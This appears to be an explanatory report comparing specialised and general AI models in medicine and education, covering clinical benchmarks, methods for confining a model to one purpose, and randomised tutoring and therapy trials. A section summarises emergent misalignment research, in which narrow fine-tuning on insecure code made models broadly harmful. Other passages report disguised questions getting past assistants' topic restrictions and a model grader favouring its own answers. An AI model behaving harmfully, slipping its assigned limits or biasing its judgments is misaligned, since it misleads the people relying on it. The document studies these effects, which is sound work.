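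In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a revised study with newer general models. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), peer reviewers had objected to the use of public test questions, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from doctors. Twelve doctors rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the general models again did better. OpenEvidence publicly demanded a retraction. It said the researchers had hidden a conflict of interest, because it had refused their request for access to its system for a product of their own. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that they had disclosed their interests as the journal required. The 2025 version discloses that he consulted for Google, which makes Gemini.

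Later that month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence and asked 149 doctors to compare pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written each one. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search.

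Doctors rated OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, and saw no difference in about 40%. Across all three rivals, OpenEvidence won on accuracy an average of 24.7 percentage points more often than it lost. That lead fell to 9.6 points when Feng and colleagues counted only answers that doctors called "much better". Its largest lead, 38.8 points, was on the quality of its sources.

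OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection for this test, ran the survey and paid the doctors. None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, however, and one of them analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the survey. Registered users of OpenEvidence favoured it more strongly than other doctors did, but both groups put it first.

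### Who asks and who marks

Each study took its real questions from doctors who had already chosen either a specialised or a general product. Feng and colleagues used queries to OpenEvidence and report that Oermann's group took its 100 questions from a version of ChatGPT licensed to an organisation. Doctors may use the two products for different things. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, each study used the kind of question that doctors trust its source product to answer, and both results could be correct.

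Feng and colleagues also excluded requests for translation, documentation and summaries. That was sensible in a study of clinical advice, but a hospital that wants one product for all its paperwork also needs to know how well the tools do these tasks.

The source of the questions cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Feng and colleagues also tried 187 questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence came first again, leading by 14.1 points on accuracy, whereas it had come last on HealthBench in the 2025 test. The versions of OpenEvidence tested were nine months apart, and the general models had changed as well. The marking also differed, as Vishwanath and colleagues had an AI model check each answer against a list of criteria, while Feng and colleagues had specialists choose between two answers.

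Using an AI model as a marker can introduce serious errors. Feng and colleagues had the three general models repeat the doctors' comparisons, with the names of the systems removed. The models mostly agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 clearly favoured its own answers and tended to rank the systems in the opposite order to the doctors. This is a reason to doubt the near-perfect score that GPT-4.1 gave GPT-5, though a marker that follows a fixed list of criteria is less open to this bias than one that picks the better answer.

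Doctors have biases too. In Feng and colleagues' test, each system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. A buyer who prefers short answers might therefore rank GPT-5.5 higher. OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points on accuracy when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead.

MedQA has become too easy to distinguish the best models. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that Darwin, a new OpenEvidence model, answered all 660 questions correctly in the company's own test in 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, or about two mistakes. By the rule of three, a perfect result on 660 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.45%, so Darwin may be no more accurate than Claude. OpenEvidence had previously announced a perfect score on licensing-exam questions, but Vishwanath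 and colleagues later measured 89.6%.

### The cost of an answer

Neither Vishwanath and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues compared the cost of the answers, though cost is often the main reason to choose a small specialised model. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that running popular models now uses more energy than training them. They would replace one very large model with many small ones, each specialised in a single field. A small general model would split up each question and send the parts to the relevant models, so a question about a new drug might go to a legal model and a biochemistry model.

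They expect this arrangement to use far less energy per question, and simple arithmetic makes that plausible. A model does roughly two calculations per parameter for each token it produces, so a model with 3 billion parameters needs about a hundredth of the computation per token that one with 300 billion needs.

The saving disappears if the small model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers and the large one answers in 200, because both then do the same amount of work. The saving also shrinks if the large model uses only 10 billion of its 300 billion parameters for each token. It then does little more than three times the small model's work per token, although it still needs enough memory to hold all 300 billion.

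Dividing a question among experts also creates more chances for error. If the model that splits up the drug question does so correctly 95% of the time, and each of the two experts is right 95% of the time, all three are right in only about 86% of cases. Belova and colleagues want the experts to reconcile their findings, which might catch some of the errors but would take more computing.

Suppose that a small model costs a tenth of a cent per request and gets 10% of requests wrong, while a general model costs one cent and gets 5% wrong. The small model gives 900 correct answers per dollar and the general model gives 95, but the general model is cheaper overall once the average mistake costs the buyer more than 18 cents. The small model would suit a firm that sorts customer emails into folders, where a misplaced message wastes a few seconds. A hospital writing to patients about their medicines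 should pay the extra 0.9 cents per request for the general model.

The buyer could also use both models. If the small model passes on to the general model the fifth of requests it is most likely to get wrong, the average cost is 0.3 cents per request. The accuracy depends on how well the small model identifies those requests, which the buyer would have to test.

Systems can also give better answers by taking longer, so a test result depends on the setting used. According to TechTarget, OpenEvidence now offers doctors one model that answers in under five seconds, another that takes about 30 seconds and a third that takes five minutes and searches repeatedly. A test of the fastest version against a general model allowed to reason for several minutes would measure the effect of the time limits more than the effect of specialisation.

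### An auction among specialists

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, let specialists and generalists compete for work. They created a population of AI agents, each with a prompt specifying when to act and what to do. At every step of a task, the agents whose conditions for acting were met bid in an auction, and the highest bidder acted. It paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it and collected any reward the task produced. An agent could therefore make money by leaving the work in a state that another agent would pay to continue from. All agents paid rent. The software removed those that went bankrupt and made altered copies of the richest.

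In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, specialist agents answered questions about company accounts, each limited to one of four tools. The researchers then added a generalist that could use all four. It multiplied briefly after about eleven tasks but soon fell back to a single agent. Specialists in company filings and in web search grew to between five and eight agents each. The researchers suggest that the generalist's prompt had filled with broad instructions for many situations, while the specialists' prompts had become more precise.

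All these agents ran on the same general model and differed only in their prompts, tools and bids, so neither side had the advantage of a newer or larger model. The experiment therefore supports giving a general model focused roles, as Drexler recommended, but offers no evidence for training separate models.

Dividing the work gave a modest and unreliable advantage. On the finance questions, the specialists averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for one agent with every tool. On school mathematics problems, Qi and colleagues emphasise the best run from dividing the work, which scored 57.0%, against 51.9% for a single agent that could attempt the whole problem. The average across runs with divided work was only 43.9%.

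Another test was a design problem in computer hardware, with a score that combines energy use and delay, so lower is better. DOSA, a method built for this kind of problem, scored 80.2. A single agent running on Gemma, a general model from Google, scored 43.1, and the auction system with the same model scored 39.3. Replacing the purpose-built method with a general model lowered the score by 46%, and dividing the work among specialists lowered it by another 9%.

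| Source | Test | Specialised system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* | Tasks with clinical text, 2023 | Better, with 345 million parameters | Worse, with examples in the prompt |
| *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* | Relevant, evidence-based answers, 2024 | 24% and 58% | 2–10% |
| *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* | 2024 programming olympiad, 50 submissions | 213 points | 395.64 points |
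| Vishwanath and colleagues | MedQA, 2025 | 88.4–89.6% | 91.4–96.2% |
| Vishwanath and colleagues | HealthBench, 2025 | 74.3–75.2% | 87.7–97.0% |
| Feng and colleagues | Wins minus losses on accuracy, 2026 | +24.7 points | −21.1 to −1.5 points |
| TechTarget | MedQA, OpenEvidence's own test, 2026 | 100% | 99.1–99.7% |
| Qi and colleagues | Hardware design, lower is better, 2026 | 80.2 | 43.1 |
| Qi and colleagues | Finance questions, same model on both sides, 2026 | 52.5% on average | 45.0% |

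### A fairer comparison

"Specialised" means very different things in these tests. The clinical models of 2023 were trained on hospital notes, o1-ioi had a strategy for one contest, and the finance agents had little more than a prompt and a tool. Vishwanath and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know how OpenEvidence and UpToDate are built. If a clinical tool runs on last year's general model, it may lose to this year's even though its medical additions are valuable. Its owner could then overtake the newer model by replacing the older one inside the tool.

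To test Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction properly, researchers could take two copies of one model and train one further on medicine and the other on a broad mixture of data, using the same amount of computing power for each. Both copies would have the same search tools and time to answer, and doctors would write new questions after the training finished. If the medical copy scored higher, its specialised training would be the likely reason.

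A hospital choosing a product this year has less need for such a test. If a general model is better because its developer spent a hundred times as much on it, patients still get the better answer. But the hospital needs recent results. Feng and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, and within three months OpenEvidence was comparing its new model with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

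### Which tasks suit which model

Small specialised models have their best chance when a task has a fixed set of answers and people repeat it very often, because the team can collect labelled examples and the saving on each request adds up. The 2023 clinical results came from tasks like this, but general models have improved so much since then that a team should repeat the comparison before paying for a specialised model.

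Access to data is a more durable advantage. ChatRWD could answer questions that published research had not covered because it could run a new study, and a general model cannot make up for missing evidence by reasoning better. OpenEvidence's rivals could search the web, so its lead on source quality, which grew to 59.3 points when doctors could see the citations, suggests that careful selection of material also matters. However, this advantage belongs to whoever controls the data, and the specialised product may lose its lead if the owner connects the same records to a general model.

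A specialised model risks being overtaken on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, because developers of general models can train on them cheaply and good scores attract customers. General models overtook o1-ioi within months and now make almost no mistakes on MedQA. Belova and colleagues, who favour specialised models, agree that general models already reason well in mathematics and programming. They expect specialised models to do better in fields such as medicine and law, once experts have set out the concepts and rules in a form that software can use. Experts would have to do this for each field, and the comparison should include the cost of their work.

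General models have a clearer advantage when requests are varied or take an unexpected form. A clinic might need a referral letter, a translation and a second opinion within an hour, and three specialised tools would cost more to buy and take longer to learn than one general model. The advantage is smaller for data unlike ordinary text or pictures, such as the protein structures that AlphaFold predicts, because broad training on the web provides little relevant information.

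## Experiments in confining a general model to one purpose

A hospital may not want a general model's other abilities even if the model writes the best discharge summaries. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant meant to explain how to configure clinical research software. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, its answer could breach regulations or professional rules even if the answer is medically correct.

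Developers have five main ways to narrow a general model:

| Method | What the developer does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes a system prompt, a standing text that tells the model its job and what to refuse | Nothing inside the model |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples of the job and of refusals | The model's internal numbers, often only slightly |
| Distillation | Trains a smaller model to reproduce the general model's outputs on the job | The smaller model learns only from those outputs |
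| Pruning | Deletes the parts of the network that matter least to the job, then retrains the rest | The network shrinks |
| Data filtering | Removes a subject from the training text before training begins | The model never reads about that subject |

### Telling a model to stay on its subject

Writing instructions takes almost no effort, so most developers start with them. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well instructions confine 20 models that anyone can download and six commercial ones. They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for a bank and one for a personnel department. Each prompt described the job, listed what to refuse and gave examples. The researchers then asked each assistant questions about its job, along with factual exam questions plainly outside it.

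GPT-5 answered 99% of the legitimate questions and refused 98% of the irrelevant ones. Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, answered legitimate questions just as often but refused only 25% of the irrelevant ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper commercial model, refused 8% of the irrelevant questions. A developer who tests a system prompt on one model therefore learns little about how the prompt will work on another.

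When Lei and colleagues disguised the irrelevant questions, most of the downloadable models refused fewer than half of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 still refused more than 95%. The researchers also got past leading commercial models with another method, which they chose not to publish. After answering one irrelevant question, most of the models they retested refused less often for the rest of the conversation, so testing only one question per conversation will overstate how well an assistant keeps to its job.

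Reminding models of their instructions after each question helped some of them a great deal. With the reminder, a larger Llama model refused 98% of undisguised off-topic questions, up from 70%, and still answered 98% of legitimate ones. But the same reminder made Google's Gemma 3 refuse nearly two thirds of legitimate questions.

### Training a model to refuse

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) also found that instructions were not enough to confine a model, and compared them with several kinds of training. In one experiment, they allowed a 7-billion-parameter model to do six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles and judging whether a review was favourable, and trained it to answer "I cannot answer that" to requests for mathematics and programming. They then tested it on kinds of request that were not in its training, such as biology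 questions and requests for recipes.

With instructions alone, the model refused 70% of the mathematics and programming requests and 42% of the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning raised the first rate to 95% but lowered the second to 28%. The model had learned to refuse mathematics but had not learned to refuse everything outside its job. Fine-tuning worked much better in other experiments that used more varied examples of unwanted requests.

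Yunis and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which trains a model in a way that disrupts its internal processing of unwanted requests. This method was hard to adjust, but the resulting model refused 79% of the unfamiliar requests. A separate classifier that read the model's internal activity caught 91% of them, but it also rejected 19% of permitted requests. The fine-tuned model rejected only 1% of permitted requests. On permitted tasks, fine-tuning produced answers closest to the reference answers, tied with fine-tuning followed by circuit breaking.

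A hospital could do this kind of training, since most of the methods worked with as few as 128 examples. Collecting a varied sample of requests the model should refuse is harder, because the hospital has specified only what the model is for.

### Cutting a small model out of a large one

Refusal training leaves the unwanted abilities inside the model. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether developers could instead build a strong model with only the wanted skill, either by training it on that skill alone or by extracting it from a general model.

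The first experiment used an artificial puzzle. A network received a string of ones and zeros and had to determine whether certain positions held an odd or even number of ones. Four simple tasks each involved four positions, and a harder task involved all sixteen. A network cannot learn the harder task gradually, because even with fifteen of the digits it could only guess the answer.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks, and 27 of them learned the harder one. Those 27 succeeded even though only a fifth of their examples came from the harder task. The researchers trained another 40 networks on the harder task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. They suggest that the successful networks first worked out the four simple answers and then combined them.

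This is a difficulty for purpose-first developers who want to train a specialised model from scratch. They could add the simpler tasks to the training data, but they would have to know which ones the hard task depends on, and nobody has such a list for writing a discharge summary. Training on a broad mixture of text supplies many of them without anyone having to identify them. However, Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. They did not measure how many useful jobs resemble the puzzle.

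The researchers then tried to narrow networks that had already learned several skills. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family of puzzles and briefly retrained the network. Often it could still recover some of its ability on the other family, because the two skills shared neurons. When they added a round of training that penalised the network for spreading its work across many neurons, it could not recover the unwanted skill, however many neurons they deleted.

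Pruning also produced efficient small models. The researchers cut down a network that read all ten handwritten digits into smaller ones that read only the even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch to reach a given size. It also did better when they cut down a one-billion-parameter Llama model to predict Python code. The comparison doesn't count the original training of Llama, so it applies to a team that already has a general model.

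After retraining, the Llama model did about as well when the researchers had deleted parts at random as when they had deleted the parts least relevant to Python. If the model had kept its knowledge of Python in one place, random deletion should have done more damage than targeted deletion. Michaud and colleagues also did not test what the pruned digit readers and Python models could still do on other tasks. They showed that pruning makes a model smaller, which saves money, but only their puzzle networks provide evidence that pruning makes a model narrower. Anyone who wants to distil a safe narrow agent from a general model, as Bengio and colleagues propose, would need that evidence for real tasks.

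### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The strongest evidence that a developer can keep an ability out of a language model comes from removing text before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters to limit their knowledge of the biology most relevant to weapons. The stricter filter removed any document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

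The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they could not compare a list of possible answers. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. When they tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training on the subject, the filtering held for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred.

Accidental damage matters more to an ordinary buyer. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless encyclopaedia articles, as a company might fine-tune one on its own documents. The fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking in an unfiltered model but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. They cite a similar finding by Lee and colleagues, who used distillation to keep unwanted abilities out of models with up to 500 million parameters.

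Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical licensing questions, did slightly worse in biology and kept their abilities in other subjects.

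Filtering has two limits that matter for a product. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use the missing information if a passage supplied it, so a search tool may restore much of what was filtered out. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for toxic behavior. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to prompt into toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be offensive without precise knowledge.

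Filtering also leaves the model general, with one subject missing. To produce a model that only writes discharge summaries, a developer would have to filter out everything that summaries do not need, and Michaud and colleagues' puzzle shows how that could prevent the model from learning to write them. Filtering therefore suits a government that wants to exclude a few subjects better than a hospital that wants a model for one purpose.

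### A missing ability and a forbidden one

A model that lacks an ability and a model trained not to use it may score the same on an ordinary test. The difference appears when someone tries to recover the ability. Even 3,000 refusals in a row give little assurance that the model will refuse a person who searches for wordings the tester did not try.

To check whether an ability is really missing, a tester can train the model on the subject and measure how much training it needs to catch up with an unfiltered model. If a few examples are enough, the model had the ability all along. Rathi and Radford used this test to compare filtering with unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Their largest filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up as a model treated with unlearning.

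O'Brien and colleagues think such results could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. The argument would be that the model cannot do the harmful thing, which is easier to defend than a claim that it will always decline. But such a test shows only that the methods the testers tried did not work. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of good material to be a bigger obstacle, since the collections of documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

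Lacking knowledge of a subject also does not stop a model from answering questions about it. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". A hospital would not want its appointments assistant to give such inaccurate medical advice, so it would also need the model to refuse medical questions.

Rathi and Radford found that removing medical words from a model's training data works well with refusal training. After the same refusal training, the filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. They think this is because the filtered model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But it was worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to permit one and forbid the other.

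Refusals are good enough for many products. If a staff member persuades the discharge tool to write a recipe, the hospital loses a few cents. The model needs to lack the ability altogether when a single failure could be very damaging, or when the developer publishes the model for anyone to download and modify.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code became harmful in other ways too, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the effect disappeared when Betley's team presented the insecure code as material for a security course. The code was nearly identical, so the apparent intention behind it must have made the difference.

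*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports the same effect after training on incorrect answers in many other fields. It suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that bad examples strengthen the unpleasant ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with an experiment. Throughout fine-tuning, the researchers blocked a pattern of internal activity associated with such characters, and the rate of harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned, the rate rose as high as 45.4%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

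The effect depends on the form of the training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make models harmful, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect also varied from one test question to another, and that changing the training schedule did not produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

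All these experiments used harmful or incorrect training examples, so they don't suggest that good discharge summaries would corrupt a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that a small amount of good data on an unrelated subject could reverse the damage. But a hospital that fine-tunes a model on years of summaries may not know how many contain bad advice, and a test confined to summaries could miss a change in how the model answers other questions.

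This weakens one of the main advantages of a stated purpose, that testers can concentrate on one job. A model that can only read digits doesn't need to be tested for the opinions it expresses, because it can't express any. But a general model fine-tuned for one job still needs some tests outside that job, at least if users can type whatever they like.

### From small models to the largest

Nearly all the experiments on pruning and filtering used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the unfiltered version answered half of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, and never trained them to hold a conversation. Rathi and Radford's largest model was about a quarter the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models.

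The results on filtering are mixed for larger models. Filtering put models further behind in medicine as their size increased, which suggests that it might work even better in the largest models. But the bigger filtered models also needed less medical text to catch up, as a share of their original training. A much more capable model might also work out the missing facts from related subjects that the filter left in, and tests on a model with 1.8 billion parameters are weak evidence of whether it could.

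Lei and colleagues tested whether leading commercial models could be confined, but only by instructions, since outsiders cannot prune those models or filter their training data. Companies have since replaced the tested versions.

Michaud and colleagues raise the deeper question of whether a general model's breadth comes from many separate skills or from a single method of reasoning that it applies to everything. If the skills are separate, a developer should eventually be able to extract one without the rest. If the model relies on a single method, a narrow model may never match the general model at its one job.

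## Trials with students, patients and clinicians

A homework assistant could solve every problem on a benchmark correctly, yet pupils who copied its answers might learn nothing. A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out whether an AI system helps people. Chance decides who gets the system and who gets an alternative, so the groups should differ only in what they receive.

### Two chatbots on the same model

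*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic and the students practised on set problems. The students then took an exam on very similar problems without help.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only textbooks and notes, with those plus an open chatbot, or with those plus a tutor chatbot. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4 and used the same chat window. The open chatbot's prompt contained the problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. The tutor's prompt also contained the correct solution, the mistakes that teachers expected, and an instruction to give hints but never the full answer.

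| How students practised | Average practice score | Average exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The open chatbot raised students' practice scores by about half, but they then did 17% worse in the exam than students who had never had AI. Students with the tutor did far better in practice and about the same in the exam as those without AI. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the tutor's design reduced a harm, which is not evidence of a gain in learning. Students with the open chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

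Bastani and colleagues think students used the open chatbot to copy answers. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent the chatbot that question, it was right only 51% of the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam questions, which suggests that few students had followed the reasoning.

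Unlike the open chatbot, the tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students. The trial cannot fully separate the effects of these two differences, but the first matters less with newer models. The researchers' estimates imply that on problems GPT-4 always solved correctly, the open chatbot raised practice scores by 36 percentage points, about as much as the tutor did. An open chatbot using a newer model that rarely makes mistakes in school mathematics could therefore do the same, but students could still copy its answers.

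### Students who learned from an ordinary chatbot

An open chatbot does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT or a similar product. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others' average of 56.3%.

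This gain was 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which would lift an average student above roughly 61% of those without AI. Some students admitted breaking the rules in the first test, and leaving them out reduces the gain to 0.15. A week later the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Students who had asked ChatGPT to explain things kept most of their advantage for the week. The few who had it do the work for them wrote much better essays in the first session, but that advantage disappeared when they wrote alone. But the students had chosen how to use ChatGPT, so those who delegated the essay may have been less interested to begin with.

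To get round this problem, Contractor and Reyes looked for experiments that randomly steered students towards different ways of using the same AI tool. They found six, including the Turkish trial. In four of them, encouraging students to do their own thinking raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

One of the exceptions shows that a team can choose a good purpose, follow educational theory and still build a tool no better than the ordinary product. Bassner and colleagues randomised programming students in Munich to a purpose-built tutor, ChatGPT or no AI. Both kinds of AI helped students complete the exercise, but neither group learned more than the students who worked without AI. In another trial, in Berlin, Fischer and colleagues made some students read for ten minutes before they could use an AI tutor. Those students' estimated gain was 0.13 standard deviations,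 compared with 0.34 for students who had the tutor throughout.

### Tutors in ordinary courses

Many trials compare an AI tutor with teaching rather than with another chatbot. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. One group used a specially designed tutor at home while the other attended an active-learning class, and the groups swapped the next week. *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), a post on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, quotes the researchers as saying that they developed the tutor through "content-rich prompt engineering", which meant giving a general model detailed instructions and material.

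The published paper claims that students' median gain with the tutor was more than double the gain in class. A re-analysis with the same main title, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), traces that figure to an odd calculation, in which the researchers subtracted the median pre-test score of everyone in the study from each later score. Comparing each student's own two scores instead gives a median gain only about 31% larger with the tutor. After adjusting for pre-test scores, students did about 19% better on the final test with the tutor, or 16% better among the 63% of students who took part in both weeks.

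That is still a substantial benefit. But the students with the tutor also worked at home rather than in class, and no comparison group used ordinary ChatGPT. The result therefore shows that a designed tutor can compete with good teaching, but not how much of the benefit came from the design.

In a larger trial in Sierra Leone, the LearnLM Team (2026) randomised 48 mathematics classrooms with 1,763 pupils, according to Contractor and Reyes. For eight weeks, some classrooms used Guided Learning, a teaching feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons, while the others continued as usual. Pupils with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a final test without AI. The LearnLM Team belongs to Google, so Google was testing its own product. The trial also shows that a company with a general chatbot can add a teaching design to it rather than leave that work to makers of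 specialised products.

Besides withholding answers, a well-designed AI tutor can adjust the difficulty of the problems it sets. The Hechinger Report describes a trial in a Python course in which all the students used the same AI tutor. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, while the software adjusted the difficulty for the rest as they progressed. The second group did better in the final exam. With a general-purpose chatbot, students usually have to choose the next problem themselves, and they may not know what to practise.

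AI can also help the teacher. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a button that gave human tutors advice during online mathematics lessons. The trial involved more than 700 tutors and 1,000 pupils in the southern United States. The 2025 version of the paper reports that pupils of the lower-rated tutors benefited most, becoming nine percentage points more likely to master a topic. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

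Few of these trials followed students for long. In Turkey, students took the exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice, and the delayed test in the American trial came only a week later. *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Teacher-Supervised AI-Assisted Closed-Loop Learning Model* suggests that early gains may not last. In a randomised trial with 386 students of animal physiology, those who had AI and a supervising teacher averaged 94.3 in the course exam, compared with 89.1 for the others. In the next course they averaged 85.9, compared with 84.3 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

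### A therapy chatbot and a clinical assistant

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, is closer to a specialised model than these tutors are, because its developers wrote their own training material based on established methods of psychotherapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, March 2025) reports a trial in which 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder were randomly assigned to Therabot or to a waiting list. Treatment lasted four weeks, according to Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025).

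Therabot users' symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list. The percentages still overstate the chatbot's effect if people on the waiting list also improved. People often volunteer for a trial when they feel at their worst, and some would recover anyway. If depression had fallen by 20% on the waiting list, for example, only 31 of the 51 percentage points would be due to the chatbot.

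Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, reasonably defends comparing it with no treatment. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), he says there are about 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider, so many of them would otherwise get no care. But most of those people can open a general chatbot on their phones. Heinz and colleagues object that companion chatbots are "not trained or evaluated" for symptoms this serious. Their objection is a good reason to include a companion chatbot in the next trial, with safeguards, but it is not evidence that Therabot would do better.

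Without such a group, nobody can tell whether Therabot's special training mattered. Its users may have benefited from its design, from daily reminders to use it, or just from having something to talk to. The two professors who led the trial were testing their own software. They warned that chatbots of this kind can become dangerous in a crisis if no clinician supervises them.

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, has tried both narrow and general tools for its clinicians. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda first used decision trees that showed reminders for some common conditions, but these fixed rules didn't work well for the variety of patients who came in. Penda then built an assistant on a general language model and saw some improvements in care. The model had the breadth that the rules lacked, but Penda still had to define the assistant's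 task, including when it should interrupt, because clinicians who see too many alerts begin to ignore them. Penda's account of these early versions doesn't separate the effect of the new model from that of the redesign.

A hospital should also check how using AI affects clinicians' own skills. Contractor and Reyes cite experiments on other professionals, which had mixed results. Software developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI did substantially worse on a later test without AI. An AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones.

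### What the designed tools owe to their models

All the trials in the table were randomised, but only the first two compared a designed tutor with an open chatbot.

| Trial | Participants | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | 839 school students in the main analysis | Tutor, open chatbot, no AI | Exam scores similar with the tutor and no AI, 17% lower with the open chatbot |
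| Bassner and colleagues | 275 programming students analysed | Tutor, ChatGPT, no AI | No clear difference in learning |
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 physics students | Tutor at home, active class | Test scores about 19% higher with the tutor, on re-analysis |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Chatbot allowed or forbidden | 0.28 standard deviations higher with the chatbot, 0.21 after a week |
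| LearnLM Team | 1,423 pupils analysed | Gemini lessons, ordinary lessons | 0.26 standard deviations higher with Gemini |
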